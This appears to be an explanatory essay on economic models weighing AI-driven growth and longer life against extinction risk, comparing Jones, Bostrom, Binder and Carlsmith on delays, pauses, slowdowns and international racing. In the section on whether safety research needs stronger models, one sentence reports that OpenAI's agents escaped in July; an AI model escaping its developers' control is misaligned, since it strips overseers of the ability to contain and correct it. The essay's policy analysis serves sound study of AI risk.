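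In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000, or six times the average person's yearly consumption of roughly $40,000. With 10% growth and a 1% risk, the ratio of growth to risk is 10, so people should use the AI until they are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their yearly consumption.

How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them, which economists measure with a number, γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's welfare. People should then use the AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer but carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, welfare has an upper limit and extra consumption soon adds little. People should then stop after 4.5 years, when they are 57% richer and have accepted a 4% risk. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, they should not use the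 AI at all in either case.

Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble and allows AI to reduce ordinary deaths. The table shows the highest chance of extinction worth accepting.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, but halving the death rate justifies a risk of more than one in four, because longer life loses its value more slowly than extra consumption does. Bostrom's high limits on acceptable risk therefore come mostly from his assumption about medicine, and someone who expects AI to bring wealth but little extra life should be much more cautious.

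Placing more weight on the future can raise or lower the acceptable extinction risk in Jones's model. With infinite consumption, a γ of 2 and no medical benefit, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction would destroy more of what people value. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, because many future people would live longer too.

Jones asks whether to use AI and mentions that waiting until it is safer might be best, but he leaves that option out of his model. *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk* (Houlden, 2024) extends Jones's model to cover pauses. In August 2025, Houlden reported an error in the code behind the pause results. In the corrected results, a pause is the best choice in some cases.

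### Future generations

Jones counts future people, while Bostrom leaves them for later work. Carlsmith thinks ignoring them would be a glaring moral omission. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls Bostrom's position abhorrent in present circumstances and contrasts its focus on people alive today with Bostrom's earlier concern for the distant future.

In Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021), humanity as a whole should keep waiting as long as the yearly percentage increase in the chance of a safe transition exceeds the yearly risk that something else destroys humanity. Carlsmith puts that background risk, which includes nuclear war and engineered pandemics, at about 0.1% a year. If the chance of a safe transition is already 90%, another year's wait has to raise it by only about 0.09 percentage points.

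The table compares the approaches, assuming an initial risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year. It ignores discounting and changes in quality of life, and the last row also assumes that safe superintelligence would remove the background risk.

| What people want to protect | Yearly loss while waiting | Best delay | Remaining AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive today, at Bostrom's death rate | 2.5% | 8 months | 19% |
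| People alive today, at the current death rate | 0.76% | 11 years | 6% |
| Humanity's survival | 0.1% | 29 years | 0.9% |

Most of the disagreement about a delay of decades is therefore about values. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* argues that nobody would accept decades of devastating costs on the basis of calculations about the next billion years, because people cannot predict that far ahead. That is a reasonable objection to the 29 years, but it does not affect the case for a shorter delay, because extinction would also kill everyone alive today.

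Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and expects selfish people to accept a higher risk. Elderly or seriously ill people have particularly strong reasons to want superintelligence soon.

### Carlsmith's case for restraint

Carlsmith argues that safety research takes time, so people need a way to slow AI development if it moves faster than the research. In his view, anyone who admits that humanity might need a slowdown to survive, but refuses to prepare for one, is in effect planning to die if one is needed. He calls slowing or stopping AI development for safety "capability restraint", and he particularly wants governments to develop the ability to do this before they know whether they will need it.

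His own break-even calculation uses similar death rates and adds the background risk to humanity. He concludes that a year's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage points, depending on whose interests count. He thinks each year of delay could quite easily achieve this for at least the first few years, though perhaps not for decades. He therefore disagrees with supporters of a halt who would continue it until AI was almost perfectly safe, without considering what each further year achieved.

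Carlsmith is more worried about how governments would carry out a halt. An international agreement could concentrate power in very few hands, and democratic countries could lose ground to authoritarian ones. These dangers might outweigh the benefits of the halts actually available, even if AI remained quite risky. A leading developer that uses part of its lead to work on safety avoids most of these problems, but the lead may be short. He is more hopeful about national regulation, because governments already make airlines and nuclear plants meet safety standards.

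He also questions the common belief that rival countries will always race. Suppose a country faces a 50% chance of extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. If it expects its rival to race, it should race too. But if its rival is going slowly, racing cuts the chance of survival from 90% to 50%. The country should then race only if it considers a shared future less than 56% as good as one it leads (50 divided by 90).

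Mutual restraint can therefore be stable without enforcement if each country believes the other will keep to it. A government that does not believe in the danger would race anyway, and one that wrongly suspects its rival of cheating might too.

### Whether safety research needs stronger models

A halt achieves little if researchers cannot use the time. Much of their work requires models that have the problem they want to solve, and the better AI becomes at research, the more it can help. Carlsmith considers automated alignment research the main purpose of the extra time, since human researchers are too few and too slow.

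Under Bostrom's assumptions, the timing of a halt could matter a lot. Suppose the risk from AI is 20%. If it falls by 5% a year before developers have the critical system, a one-year halt at that stage lowers it to 19%. In his scenario the risk falls faster just after they get the system, so a one-year halt then lowers it from 20% to about 11%, which is more than eight times the reduction from the earlier halt.

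But Bostrom assumes these rates and hasn't measured them, and a late halt is dangerous too. Researchers would be working with a system that might already be able to escape, as OpenAI's agents did in July. They would also have to recognise in time that they had reached the critical point. An early halt avoids both problems and leaves time for theoretical work, which doesn't need stronger models. If that work stalls, developers can resume cautiously.

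### A steady slowdown or a stop

Some people would rather slow AI development for many years than halt it, for example by spreading one year's progress over five or ten. Nobody would then have to choose the right moment to start or end a pause. Safety researchers would keep receiving slightly stronger models, and workers and lawmakers would have more time to adapt to each one.

A slowdown and a stop can cause the same delay. Suppose AI would reach a dangerous level of capability in two years at its normal pace, and governments want it to take four. Either option could achieve this, but they would give researchers different amounts of time to work with models from the last quarter of the progress toward that level, which most closely resemble the dangerous ones.

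| Option | Dangerous level reached | Time in the last quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Stop for two years now, then continue at normal speed | After 4 years | 6 months |
| Continue at half speed | After 4 years | 1 year |
| Continue at normal speed, then stop for two years just before the dangerous level | After 4 years | 2.5 years |

A late stop gives researchers the most time with advanced models, but only if governments know where the dangerous level is. Developing AI at half speed is a compromise if they don't know. An early stop is best if the danger may be much closer than it seems.

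A stop is also easier to enforce than a slowdown, because inspectors can more easily check whether a cluster is training anything at all than whether development is going at half speed. A slowdown still requires hard safety decisions, since somebody has to choose the speed and decide whether the next model is safe enough.

Carlsmith would apply safety standards at each new level of capability, with a realistic way for developers to meet them. Development would then stop and start, and the length of each stop would depend on the evidence. He thinks it is misleading to imagine one long pause that solves the problem, followed by normal development.

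### How much safety a month buys

Several results from 2026 show what researchers can do in days or weeks. In Anthropic's April project, AI agents achieved a 97% improvement on a safety problem, according to IFP, while two human researchers achieved 23% in five to seven days. Chen and colleagues' agents also made useful progress in less than two weeks, as did OpenAI's staff during the September pause.

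These results suggest that a month could be very productive when a problem has a clear score or a known fault. They are much weaker evidence about progress on vaguer questions, such as whether a system far more capable than people would be safe. A 97% improvement on one problem does not mean that the chance of catastrophe has fallen by the same amount.

With f at 1, a delay breaks even if each month of it lowers the chance of everyone dying by about 0.06 percentage points. Research would have to remove about 0.3% of the remaining risk every month if that chance is 20%, and about 3% if it is 2%. People who think AI is already fairly safe therefore need to expect much faster safety progress to justify a delay.
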